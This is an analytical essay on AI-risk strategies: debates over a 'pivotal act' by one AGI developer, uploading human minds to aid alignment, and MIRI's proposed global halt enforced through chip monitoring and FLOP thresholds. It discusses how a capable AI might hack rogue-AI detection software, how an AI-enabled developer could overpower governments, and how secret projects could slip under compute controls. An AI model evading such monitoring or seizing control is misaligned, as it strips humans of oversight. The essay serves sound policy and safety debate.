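Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, control the equipment and decide what to do about countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen a shocking example himself "to be frank about these things being scary". Other readers objected that software able to recognize rogue AI would be so complex that a capable AI could probably hack it. And if the software detected a rogue AI in Russia or China, they added, somebody would have to decide whether to attack equipment there.

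Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, but it can make the coercion more legitimate. People accept that inspectors may close a dangerous factory, but not that a competitor may burn it down. A step-by-step process also gives people a chance to notice mistakes. However, Critch still needed to explain how so many institutions would come to agree.

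Some critics rejected the idea of a single decisive act. One commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which firefighters may save in an emergency but which gets most of its safety from many layers of protection. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that AGI is too new for general rules about complex systems to settle the matter. He asked which gradual process would lead from the present to a good future if nobody took a major deliberate step.

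In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that governments might respond to the danger in a completely unproductive way. But he thinks the search for one decisive act is misguided. Safe AI systems could speed up alignment research, provide convincing evidence of the danger, and take up opportunities that an unsafe AI would need to grow. Each would reduce the risk without having to eliminate it.

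Much depends on whether safe AI can defend people against unsafe AI. Bensinger asked another critic what would happen once anyone could train a dangerous AGI on a home computer. The critic expected governments and large companies to have much stronger AI by then, which could expose the weaker system's plans and deny it resources. If the critic is right, people could survive unsafe projects and the second premise would be false. But if attack is much easier than defense, a single home-built AGI could still be fatal. That would be as much of a problem for a treaty as for Critch's immune system.

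### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of aiming for an act by one developer without comparing that plan with aiming for joint action by governments. Every plan has drawbacks, he argued, so Critch should have asked which one would reduce the chance of extinction more. Wentworth thought a single developer was more likely to succeed "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react.

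Wentworth is right about what to compare, but his estimate is hard to believe. Multiple orders of magnitude means a factor of at least 100, so joint action could have at most a 1% chance even if the single developer were certain to succeed. The developer has to be far enough ahead, align its AI well enough, carry out the act before anyone stops it, and make the result last. If each of these had an even chance once the earlier ones had gone well, the plan would work about 6% of the time, and joint action would need a chance of 0.06% or less. Evidence that regulation is difficult is not enough to justify a number that low.

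Wentworth's best evidence was the failure to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how American officials called the virologist Michael Imperiale to a meeting in early 2012 and gave him drafts of two papers. The papers described attempts to alter a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among people. A foreign government considered one draft too dangerous to send by mail or email.

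Ten years later there was no worldwide ban. Wentworth pointed out that the world already had frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation. A ban should have been easier than controlling AI, because everyone understands a plague and the research earns little money. He asked why a demonstration of dangerous AI would make governments do any better. Yudkowsky likewise told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be "vastly simpler".

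Several people doubted the comparison. In 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, a much more costly and disruptive measure than anything it had done about pathogens. One suggested explanation is that governments react most strongly to threats to themselves. A pandemic kills people but may leave the state with more power, whereas any government would be alarmed by an AI that could overthrow it. Another reader disagreed because COVID-19 had strained both the American and Chinese governments. Others objected to relying on one case, since governments have largely managed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Byrnes, who found the comparison troubling, suggested collecting more cases to find out how often governments act.

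The United States has also restricted some of this research, though it has not banned it. The government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and replaced the pause with a review process in 2017. Wolinetz (2024), a former official at the National Institutes of Health, told the Senate that policies on risky biology had each taken years to develop and that officials had revised them over more than two decades. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order to revise oversight again, according to Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight* (2025). The order called for a suspension of federally funded work that met its definition of dangerous until a new policy was ready. The Risky Research Review Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would go further and give an independent body the final decision on grants, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Washington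 Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*.

Most of these measures apply to what one government funds, so other countries can carry on. A frightening demonstration did lead to regulation, but the regulation was slow, partial and national. This is a serious problem for Critch's argument if AGI projects are only six months apart, but less serious if governments have several years to act and only a few companies to regulate.

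### What would happen after the act

Another participant asked what the developer would do the day after destroying the world's AI chips. Every government would treat the developer as an enemy. Unless the developer could defend itself, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and resume the race in a more hostile world. Its AI would therefore need to be able to defeat every army. The developer would then have to govern the world itself or win over the governments that did. An AI that could do all this safely might be nearly as hard to build as a fully aligned superintelligence, and the pivotal act had been attractive because it was supposed to require much less than that.

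A defender replied that destroying the existing chips wouldn't qualify as a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones. The defender added that the plan didn't have to involve a war, since an AI might change people's minds instead. The critic thought that controlling world opinion would also amount to ruling the world. The critic also argued that if the strategy was workable, there should be at least one example that looked workable, and said they had never heard of one.

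Yudkowsky wrote that all the pivotal acts he knew of were too far outside acceptable opinion, so he used an example he didn't support. He may have had a better one in mind, but outsiders can't assess a plan that nobody describes, and his complaint that Critch's proposal was vague applies here too. If the failure to find a workable form counts against regulation, it must also count against pivotal acts.

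If this succeeded, a small group would hold power over everyone's future, as it might under a singleton. Soares acknowledged this risk in 2022. He thought the group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a fairer process rather than impose its own values. He expected people capable of aligning an AGI to be more likely than most to do this. That is a weak safeguard, because technical skill doesn't make people willing to give up power, and nobody could force them to.

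Scott Alexander suggested, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who find themselves able to carry one out should do so. He asked whether there was any reason to think that such teams would be biased when judging the safety of their own AI. One reason to worry, even if the average team is unbiased, is that the decision falls to whichever team is most confident, which may well be the one that has made an error. If five teams with unsafe AIs each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that theirs is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one acts on the mistake.

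### What a fair comparison needs

One participant in the debate felt that something was off about "everyone else's ideas seeming more impossible than mine own". Advocates of a pivotal act were comparing treaties, which have a long and detailed record of failure, with a plan nobody had ever tried. It is easy to imagine a single company successfully overruling every government because there are no past attempts to show how it could fail. A fairer comparison would describe both plans in the same detail.

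| | One developer acts | Governments act together |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen first | A careful developer gets far ahead | The governments that host the leading projects accept the danger |
| What has to work | A powerful AI that is safe the first time anyone uses it | Ways to find and punish secret projects |
| Who is likely to resist | Rival developers and most governments | AI companies and countries that refuse to join |
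| What has to last | Control over every later project | Cooperation as governments change |
| What failure could bring | War, theft of the AI or an unsafe AGI | An unsafe AGI, perhaps later than otherwise |

Both plans should also have to meet the same standard of success. A critic who rejects a treaty because it would only delay AGI can't accept a pivotal act that would also only delay it.

The plans also affect each other. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of acting in time if no developer is preparing a pivotal act. A developer then plans one that has a 6% chance of working if governments fail. If fear of the plan lowers the governments' chance to 5%, the total chance of success is 10.7%, slightly above the original 10%. If it lowers their chance to 3%, the total falls to 8.8%. The result depends on how much the intention to carry out a pivotal act harms cooperation, which Critch and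 Wentworth disagreed about, but neither offered evidence for an estimate.

### Where the main advocates stand now

MIRI has since given up on the plan. Its 2024 strategy update repeats Soares's verdict that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". According to a footnote quoted in a discussion of MIRI (2024), he and Yudkowsky by then believed that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less" would prevent disaster.

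Its researchers now reject even a version of the plan in which a government acts alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, considers a scenario in which one country builds advanced AI and takes control of AI development everywhere. It judges the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in this scenario and in every other it examines except an international halt. The team published a draft treaty for such a halt in November 2025.

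MIRI has therefore kept an exclusivity premise but changed the solution. This is consistent, because a pivotal act requires an aligned AGI and MIRI no longer expects anyone to build one in time. But in 2022 Yudkowsky told Critch that it was "obviously impossible in real life" for humanity to prepare an emergency means of shutting down dangerous AI, and the organization he founded now depends on governments to do something at least as difficult. Relying on governments looked better once a pivotal act seemed hopeless too. This is a reason to be cautious when experts dismiss an alternative as politically impossible.

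In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo collecting statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures that show a willingness to cooperate on AI governance. These statements are weak evidence of what China would agree to, but they count against the assumption that cooperation isn't worth attempting.

Yudkowsky's original argument still has defenders. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one reader agrees that a treaty would help a great deal, but says that restraint by the leading powers only delays AGI unless hardware and software progress stops everywhere. The same reader defends Yudkowsky's warning that people might be unable to check an AGI's plan for a pivotal act, because understanding the design could take them months or years. Another commenter criticizes MIRI's new strategy, writing that many leading experts now agree the danger is real, but that to get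 its treaty MIRI must also convince them that an indefinite halt is better than doing their best with alignment. This commenter adds that other researchers, including Byrnes, have been arguing the technical details more effectively.

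## Uploading human minds to keep pace with AI

After giving up on a pivotal act, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to make people more intelligent before anyone tried to align a superintelligence. Some strategists would go further and use whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a working model of it on a computer. Supporters make three separate claims: that only uploading can keep people relevant, that only uploaded humans would be reliably aligned, and that uploaded researchers could work fast enough to solve alignment in time.

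### Three claims about uploading

Isaak Freeman, a former doctoral student at MIT, argues that biological humans can't keep pace with AI. Machine Heart's summary of his case, *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?*, calls uploading "the only viable path" to exponential growth in intelligence. The wording is Machine Heart's and may be stronger than Freeman's, since summaries often drop an author's qualifications, as some retellings of Bostrom did. Either way, Freeman is recommending that people pursue brain emulation, which he thinks would need a joint effort comparable to the Apollo program, lasting 10 to 25 years and costing $5 billion to $50 billion. Nothing in the summary suggests that he expects this to happen merely because people need it.

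Whether uploading is the only solution depends on what it means to keep pace. If people must match AI's intelligence, very few options qualify. If they need only a good life and a say in running the world, laws and property rights might be enough without uploading, much as shareholders can own companies whose engineers know far more than they do. Such an arrangement would last only as long as AI systems, or whoever controlled them, respected it.

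The claim about alignment appears in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), which begins with an existence proof. A faster copy of someone's brain would be more capable than the original, and would probably still care about the original's family, projects and survival. So a more intelligent mind can be aligned with a less intelligent one. The essay proposes that such copies may be essentially the only example. It argues that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original, and that it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a person unless the agent contains an emulation of that person.

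The main evidence for the second idea is that the essay's author has "never seen a convincing alignment plan except for mind uploading", although many smart people have looked for one. As with string theory, this failure may be better evidence that the problem is hard for today's researchers than that no other plan exists. The idea is also partly a matter of definition. An AI that learned to predict a person's wishes in enough detail would count as containing an emulation, hence the "more steps" in the title. Almost any AI that understood someone very well might then qualify, much as Hardin counted any surviving pasture as "managed".

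David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed uploading as a way to run alignment researchers faster. *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines* outlines his ten-year plan, which he and others discussed in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). He called the plan the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The proposal has a deadline but no exclusivity premise, since its supporters present it as a third option besides slowing AI down and making researchers more productive.

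Each of the three claims sets a different requirement for an upload. To keep people relevant, an upload has to be the same person as the original, or at least count as that person. To be trustworthy, it has to keep that person's values for as long as it has power. An uploaded researcher only needs to do good research, but has to start before superintelligence arrives.

### Hanson's forecast from profit

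Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* predicts uploads, or "ems", on other grounds. He expects that once a computer can run a skilled worker's brain for less than the worker's wage, employers will make vast numbers of copies of the most productive people, and competition will push wages down toward the cost of the hardware. Nobody has to create ems for humanity's sake, because companies that use them will earn more than companies that don't. Hanson does not recommend this outcome.

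The forecast assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of AI can do most jobs. Hanson had asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human ability over the previous twenty years, and they typically answered 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total.

AI has since moved much faster. Belkin's *Lena, or the road not taken* describes brain mapping as a long but plausible route to digital intelligence that the world didn't take. Scientists are still scanning the fly brain, while AI built with nearly the same methods that existed in 2000 does more and more of the work once imagined for uploads. Profit is a better basis for a forecast than need, but employers want cheap, capable labor, and if AI supplies it, they have little reason to pay for uploads.

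Hanson now advises Eon, a San Francisco company that argues instead that uploading is needed. Its *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* states the argument in its title. The McGovern Institute published the views of several MIT neuroscientists on uploading. One of them, Ila Fiete, predicts that people will pursue it out of curiosity, because once they have an idea it is "impossible to stop". The restraint people have shown on human cloning is evidence against her prediction.

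### Reading a brain and learning its rules

An emulation requires two kinds of knowledge. Scanning records the state of one brain, including which neurons connect to which and how strongly. Functionalization means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. Without those rules, a scan is like a circuit diagram that doesn't explain what the components do. Researchers who knew the rules but had no scan could build a generic brain at best.

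A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between them. To see the synapses, technicians have to preserve a dead brain, slice it and photograph the pieces. A 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that this would take one electron microscope 190,000 years and cost about $100 billion. Another method swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It would currently take one microscope about 900,000 years. The memo estimates that this would fall to 16,000 years, at a cost of about $4 billion, if engineers can pair the method with a microscope that is 56 times faster but doesn't yet produce sharp enough images.

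In the 2023 discussion, davidad calculated that scanning a human central nervous system with microscopes would cost $120 billion. The tissue would first be swollen to eleven times its width in each direction, so it would fill 1.9 cubic meters. One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic microns a second, so finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. Powerful X-ray machines might bring the cost down to $3 billion, but X-rays show the shapes of cells much better than the proteins in their membranes, which affect how the cells respond to signals. He was about 70% confident that identifying those proteins would be an obstacle.

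Researchers understand the fastest rules best, and have well-tested equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds. Over minutes and hours, synapses grow stronger or weaker, and over days and weeks, new ones form and old ones disappear. These slow changes underlie learning and memory, but are hard to observe because a scan destroys the brain it records. djbinder thinks researchers could work out the rules by experimenting on neurons grown in a laboratory. This might cost $100 million if a million measurements were enough, or $5 billion to $10 billion if it took a hundred million, and nobody knows how many it would take.

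The plan can't speed up alignment research without the slow rules, because a researcher who forgot each idea within minutes would not solve alignment at any speed. According to one participant in the discussion, davidad had acknowledged that an upload without these rules might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. A reader objected that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes of thought, not three-second reactions.

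### Where the work stands

The simplest test animal is a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons. Scientists have been trying to simulate it for over 25 years with little success, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. They have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but the diagram alone was not enough to simulate the worm.

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In March 2026 Eon connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the simulated fly can't form memories, because the model leaves out the rules by which synapses change. Nexithon also says the simulated fly's behavior is 91% accurate, but Eon uses that figure for how well the model matched real neural responses in a 2024 paper. A model can predict many neural responses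 correctly and still behave unlike the animal over a day.

Eon has scanned 1.81 cubic millimeters of mouse brain and now scans about one cubic millimeter a month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 40 years and a human brain about 100,000 years. The company says it is speeding up, but it would have to work 10,000 times faster to finish a human brain in ten years.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the whole field. Its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says researchers could emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight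 years away and a human one probably a few decades away.

Max Schons, who led the review, gives his own estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. If the work on small animals succeeds, he optimistically expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

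### What a human emulation would cost

The memo's main estimates depend on a few assumptions.

| djbinder's estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Without AGI, the mid-2040s at the earliest | Funding stays modest, and an emulation that runs for a few seconds counts |
| With AGI, about a year or more after it arrives | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers test the method on a mouse first |
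| 10,000 to 40,000 high-end chips per emulation | Memory is the main limit, and software can ignore inactive synapses |
| $20,000 to $80,000 an hour | Each chip rents for $2 an hour |

A straightforward program running a brain at normal speed would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. Moving that much data would require at least 400,000 H100s, a type of AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a better program would update each synapse only when a signal reached it. The main difficulty would then be storing the state of every synapse. The upper estimate for this is 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the emulation would need about 40,000 chips. The lower estimates assume that researchers can delete at least the weakest half of the synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. Chips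 with more memory would also lower the count. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain these calculations, as djbinder acknowledges.

An upload would also be slower than many people imagine. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, and calculating what the neurons do takes about 11. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel from one machine to another and back. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes speeding up alignment research a hundredfold. On djbinder's figures, that would take at least twenty copies of a researcher, each running at five times human speed, and would cost about $800,000 an hour.

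The estimate for the period after AGI is 3 to 12 months to learn the rules, then 2 to 4 months to test them on a mouse, and then 2 to 4 months to scan a person. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for neurons to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue, unless it found a completely different method. djbinder doubts that it would, because any method has to extract a huge amount of fine detail from a whole brain, but admits not having thought hard about what a superintelligence might invent.

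Freeman and davidad are more optimistic about dates than djbinder, mostly because they assume much more funding. djbinder accepts that hundreds of billions of dollars would change the schedule but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI. Machine Heart gives Freeman's hardware estimate as about 50,000 H100s, close to the top of djbinder's range. But the same summary puts the requirement at 600 billion billion operations a second, so each chip would have to do about 180 times what djbinder thinks an H100 can manage on this kind of work. At least one of Machine Heart's figures must be wrong or refer to a different chip.

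### Arriving in time

Uploading human minds can solve the problem only if it works before the outcome is decided. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, then even uploading that was certain to work in 2045 would have only about a 14% chance of coming first. AGI could speed up the development of uploading, but the uploads would still arrive a year or more after a system that might already be dangerous.

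AGI may take longer than expected. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, builds on former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI is especially likely this decade because spending on computing power is growing too fast to last. If the decade passes without AGI, progress may slow, and brain emulation would have time to catch up. This is a sensible reason to fund some emulation research as a hedge, which is one option among several.

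If uploading won't be ready before dangerous AI, something else has to delay AI, such as an international halt to its development. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes the same point, presenting fast-running uploads as a way forward if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. But then uploading is no longer the only step needed, and it may not be needed at all, because a halt long enough for uploading would also give other researchers time to work on alignment.

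djbinder also calculated how much it would help to fund emulation now, so that uploads would be ready sooner during a halt. If the halt is secure, the extra speed hardly matters, and if it collapses almost immediately, uploads will be too late anyway. Speed helps most when the halt's expected length equals the time uploading takes. If both are twelve months, and the halt is equally likely to collapse in any month, it has about a 37% chance of lasting long enough. The memo estimates that spending $100 million now would save about a third of a month, which would raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

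### Whether people could trust an upload

People have long experience of one another, so they can often tell when something is seriously wrong with a human mind. But an upload has human values only if the copy is accurate, and small changes in brain chemistry alter how people feel, remember and behave. djbinder warns that slight errors in an upload's rules for how synapses change could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

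Even a perfect copy would be able to duplicate itself and perhaps outthink everyone else, a situation nobody has faced before. Some people would abuse that power. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* claims near-perfect alignment only for some people and expects most uploads to drift from their originals. It also aims to align each upload with one individual and rejects the idea of shared human values, so a great deal would depend on who was uploaded first.

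Uploads would have to compete with AI. A faithful upload inherits all the brain's inefficiencies, while developers can redesign an AI as they like. An unmodified upload would therefore probably fall behind, and one altered enough to keep up might lose the human values that were the reason for trusting it. Uploading could fail to keep people relevant even if it arrived on time and no other approach worked better.

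An upload might also not be the same person as the original. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* objects that uploading would create two copies, and proposes that an implant gradually take over the brain's functions while the person is alive. This objection is serious for someone who hopes to survive by uploading, especially since current scanning methods destroy the brain. It is less serious for alignment research, because a copy with the researcher's skills and values could do the work even if it were a different person.

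### Whether the research makes AI more dangerous

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can emulate a whole brain without first emulating parts of one, and that these partial emulations would help AI developers build more dangerous systems. The post compares this with earlier AI safety research, which sped up AI without solving alignment. One commenter mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping the wiring of whole brains, and was enthusiastic about some of those projects.

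djbinder expects the effect to be tiny. The memo credits neuroscience with about 3% of AI progress and treats $100 million as about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. An average like this is a poor guide to rare breakthroughs, though. The discovery most likely to help AI developers would be how brains learn so much from so little experience, and a useful upload requires researchers to work out how brains learn.

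### Other ways to keep up or stay safe

Each of the main alternatives has weaknesses of its own:

- *AI-assisted alignment research.* The 20,000 chips that one upload might need could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and the models already exist. But researchers would be relying on systems they don't fully trust to help them build trustworthy ones.
- *Biological enhancement.* The embryo selection or cloning that Dai favored wouldn't require anyone to emulate a brain, but waiting for the children to grow up creates the same timing problem as uploading.
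- *Brain–computer interfaces.* Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) describes a company that hopes to connect brains to computers with nanoparticles that people snort. The person would stay alive, but the biological part of the mind would be no faster than before, and the connection wouldn't make the AI at the other end any safer.
- *Training AI on brain activity.* A model that learned to predict a person's neural activity might capture more of that person than one trained on words. Participants in the davidad discussion worried that it could still behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training.
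- *Limits on AI development.* These would give all the other approaches more time, but companies and governments would have to accept them and keep to them for years.

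## A worldwide halt enforced through control of chips

MIRI's current plan combines two premises, that only a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence is acceptable and that only control over computer chips can enforce one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, calls such a halt "the only acceptable solution". People tend to assume the second premise without stating it, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) wrote that "global GPU control is the only sufficient control against ASI". (GPUs are the processors on which companies train and run most AI models.) Someone who gives the first premise a 70% chance, and the second a 70% chance if the first is true, should give a 49% chance to both being true.

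Neither work predicts a halt. Yudkowsky writes that "there ought to be a law". Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and offer it as a goal governments could approach in stages, beginning with transparency measures. They do make one forecast, that world leaders would act if they understood the danger. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt that understanding would be enough.

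The title of Yudkowsky's essay mainly concerns violence and local laws as alternatives. He wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and he argues that violence against a person or company can't stop AI, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers. A local law fails for a similar reason, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built next door. This argument is strong because one reason rules out every measure that leaves other developers free to continue. It doesn't settle whether the law should ban or license superintelligence, or whether enforcement has to rely on controlling chips.

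### The case against other plans

One of the four main alternatives to a halt that Scher and colleagues consider is licensing, in which governments approve each advanced AI system. They object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. A defender of licensing can answer that regulators don't need to know how, because they can refuse a license to any developer who can't supply convincing evidence of safety. If no developer can, the result is a halt that lasts until one can. But regulators under commercial or military pressure may accept poor evidence.

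They make the same objection to a joint international project. Its researchers would have no rivals to race against, but they still wouldn't know how to align what they built. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a version in which a single consortium develops advanced AI and governments forbid everyone else to do so. This would already be a halt for the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues list a carefully monitored global project among the possible conditions for ending their proposed halt. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about when such a project should start.

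Others would concentrate on defensive technology, such as more secure software and protection against engineered diseases. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and that attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defense eventually wins. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of the defensive approach, but in January 2025 he also suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Treating the two plans as alternatives leaves out his combination, in which chip control is a backup to defense.

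The last rival is to race ahead and use the lead to make AI safe, partly by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this plan "an irresponsible gamble" because they think early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy enough to try. Its defenders can reply that people could check the work piece by piece without trusting the system that produced it, and that a halt is also a gamble. A halt with a 3% chance of collapsing each year, perhaps because a secret project succeeded, would have a 46% chance of collapsing within twenty years. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement might fail and that it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work.

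Much of the disagreement is about the word "acceptable". Scher and colleagues reject any plan that leaves a 10% chance of extinction, and they point out that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. They also concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Their premise therefore depends on how much risk people should tolerate, and they would have to show that a halt of several decades meets the standard that the other plans fail.

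### Why chips look controllable

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the specialized chips and computing power it uses. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained its appeal in 2024. Large groups of chips are easy to detect because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). A government can also keep people from getting chips, which it can't do with an idea or a computer file that has already spread. It can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

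The draft agreement sets its limits in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation and the total measures the size of a training run:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of both requirements.

The ban would cover models well behind the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could still use existing models.

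A coalition led by the United States and China would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. It would also track new chips as they leave the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips in those facilities were running existing models or training new ones, at first through continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

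Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the limit on chips enforces the ban well. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days, and inspectors who only count chips would not notice. The count would also have to be nearly complete, because about 290 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, and the world has the equivalent of 15.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

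If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. Yudkowsky explicitly includes military force. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, he would want the coalition to destroy it with conventional weapons, even though North Korea has nuclear ones. He thinks clear warnings would make such a strike less likely. He may be right about deliberate violations, but inspectors and spies also make mistakes, and under these rules a mistake could start a war.

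### How a fixed threshold loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, a hundred times the draft's limit, and that the requirement falls by a constant factor *r* every year. It reaches 10^24 after *t* years, where

*r*^*t* = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln *r*.

With a threefold gain each year, *t* is 4.2 years. After that, a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking the limit on the size of a run. Reaching 10^22, where monitoring begins, would take twice as long.

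| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the model needs 10^24 FLOP | Years until it needs 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a study of models built between 2012 and 2023. The sixfold rate is a newer estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI on one scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the two highest rates. It covers only the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025.

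A commenter on the LessWrong version of that post objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected that excluding these models would give a rate close to the earlier estimates. The objection is a good one, but the higher rates are still relevant to a treaty, because a secret project would also be trying to match an existing model. If the first model was wasteful, though, removing that waste was a one-time gain, and nobody should expect a similar gain every year.

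Progress also comes in sudden jumps, which averages don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. A treaty organization could lower its threshold each year to keep up with steady progress, but it might have no warning of a jump like that.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the starting point may be lower than 10^26. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he attributed much of models' recent gains in capability to better algorithms, not only to more computing power. Anthropic had supported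 a California law that uses 10^26 as its threshold, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models and not necessarily the strongest. If the strongest took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. Another commenter thought that secret projects now looked easier, so a pause couldn't last as long. Both can be right. Anthropic's figures don't show that control of chips has already failed, but they do shorten the time for which it would work alone.

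### Whether scarce chips would slow the research

All the rates in the table come from years when leading companies could use as many chips as they could afford. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a strict limit might slow the improvement in efficiency.

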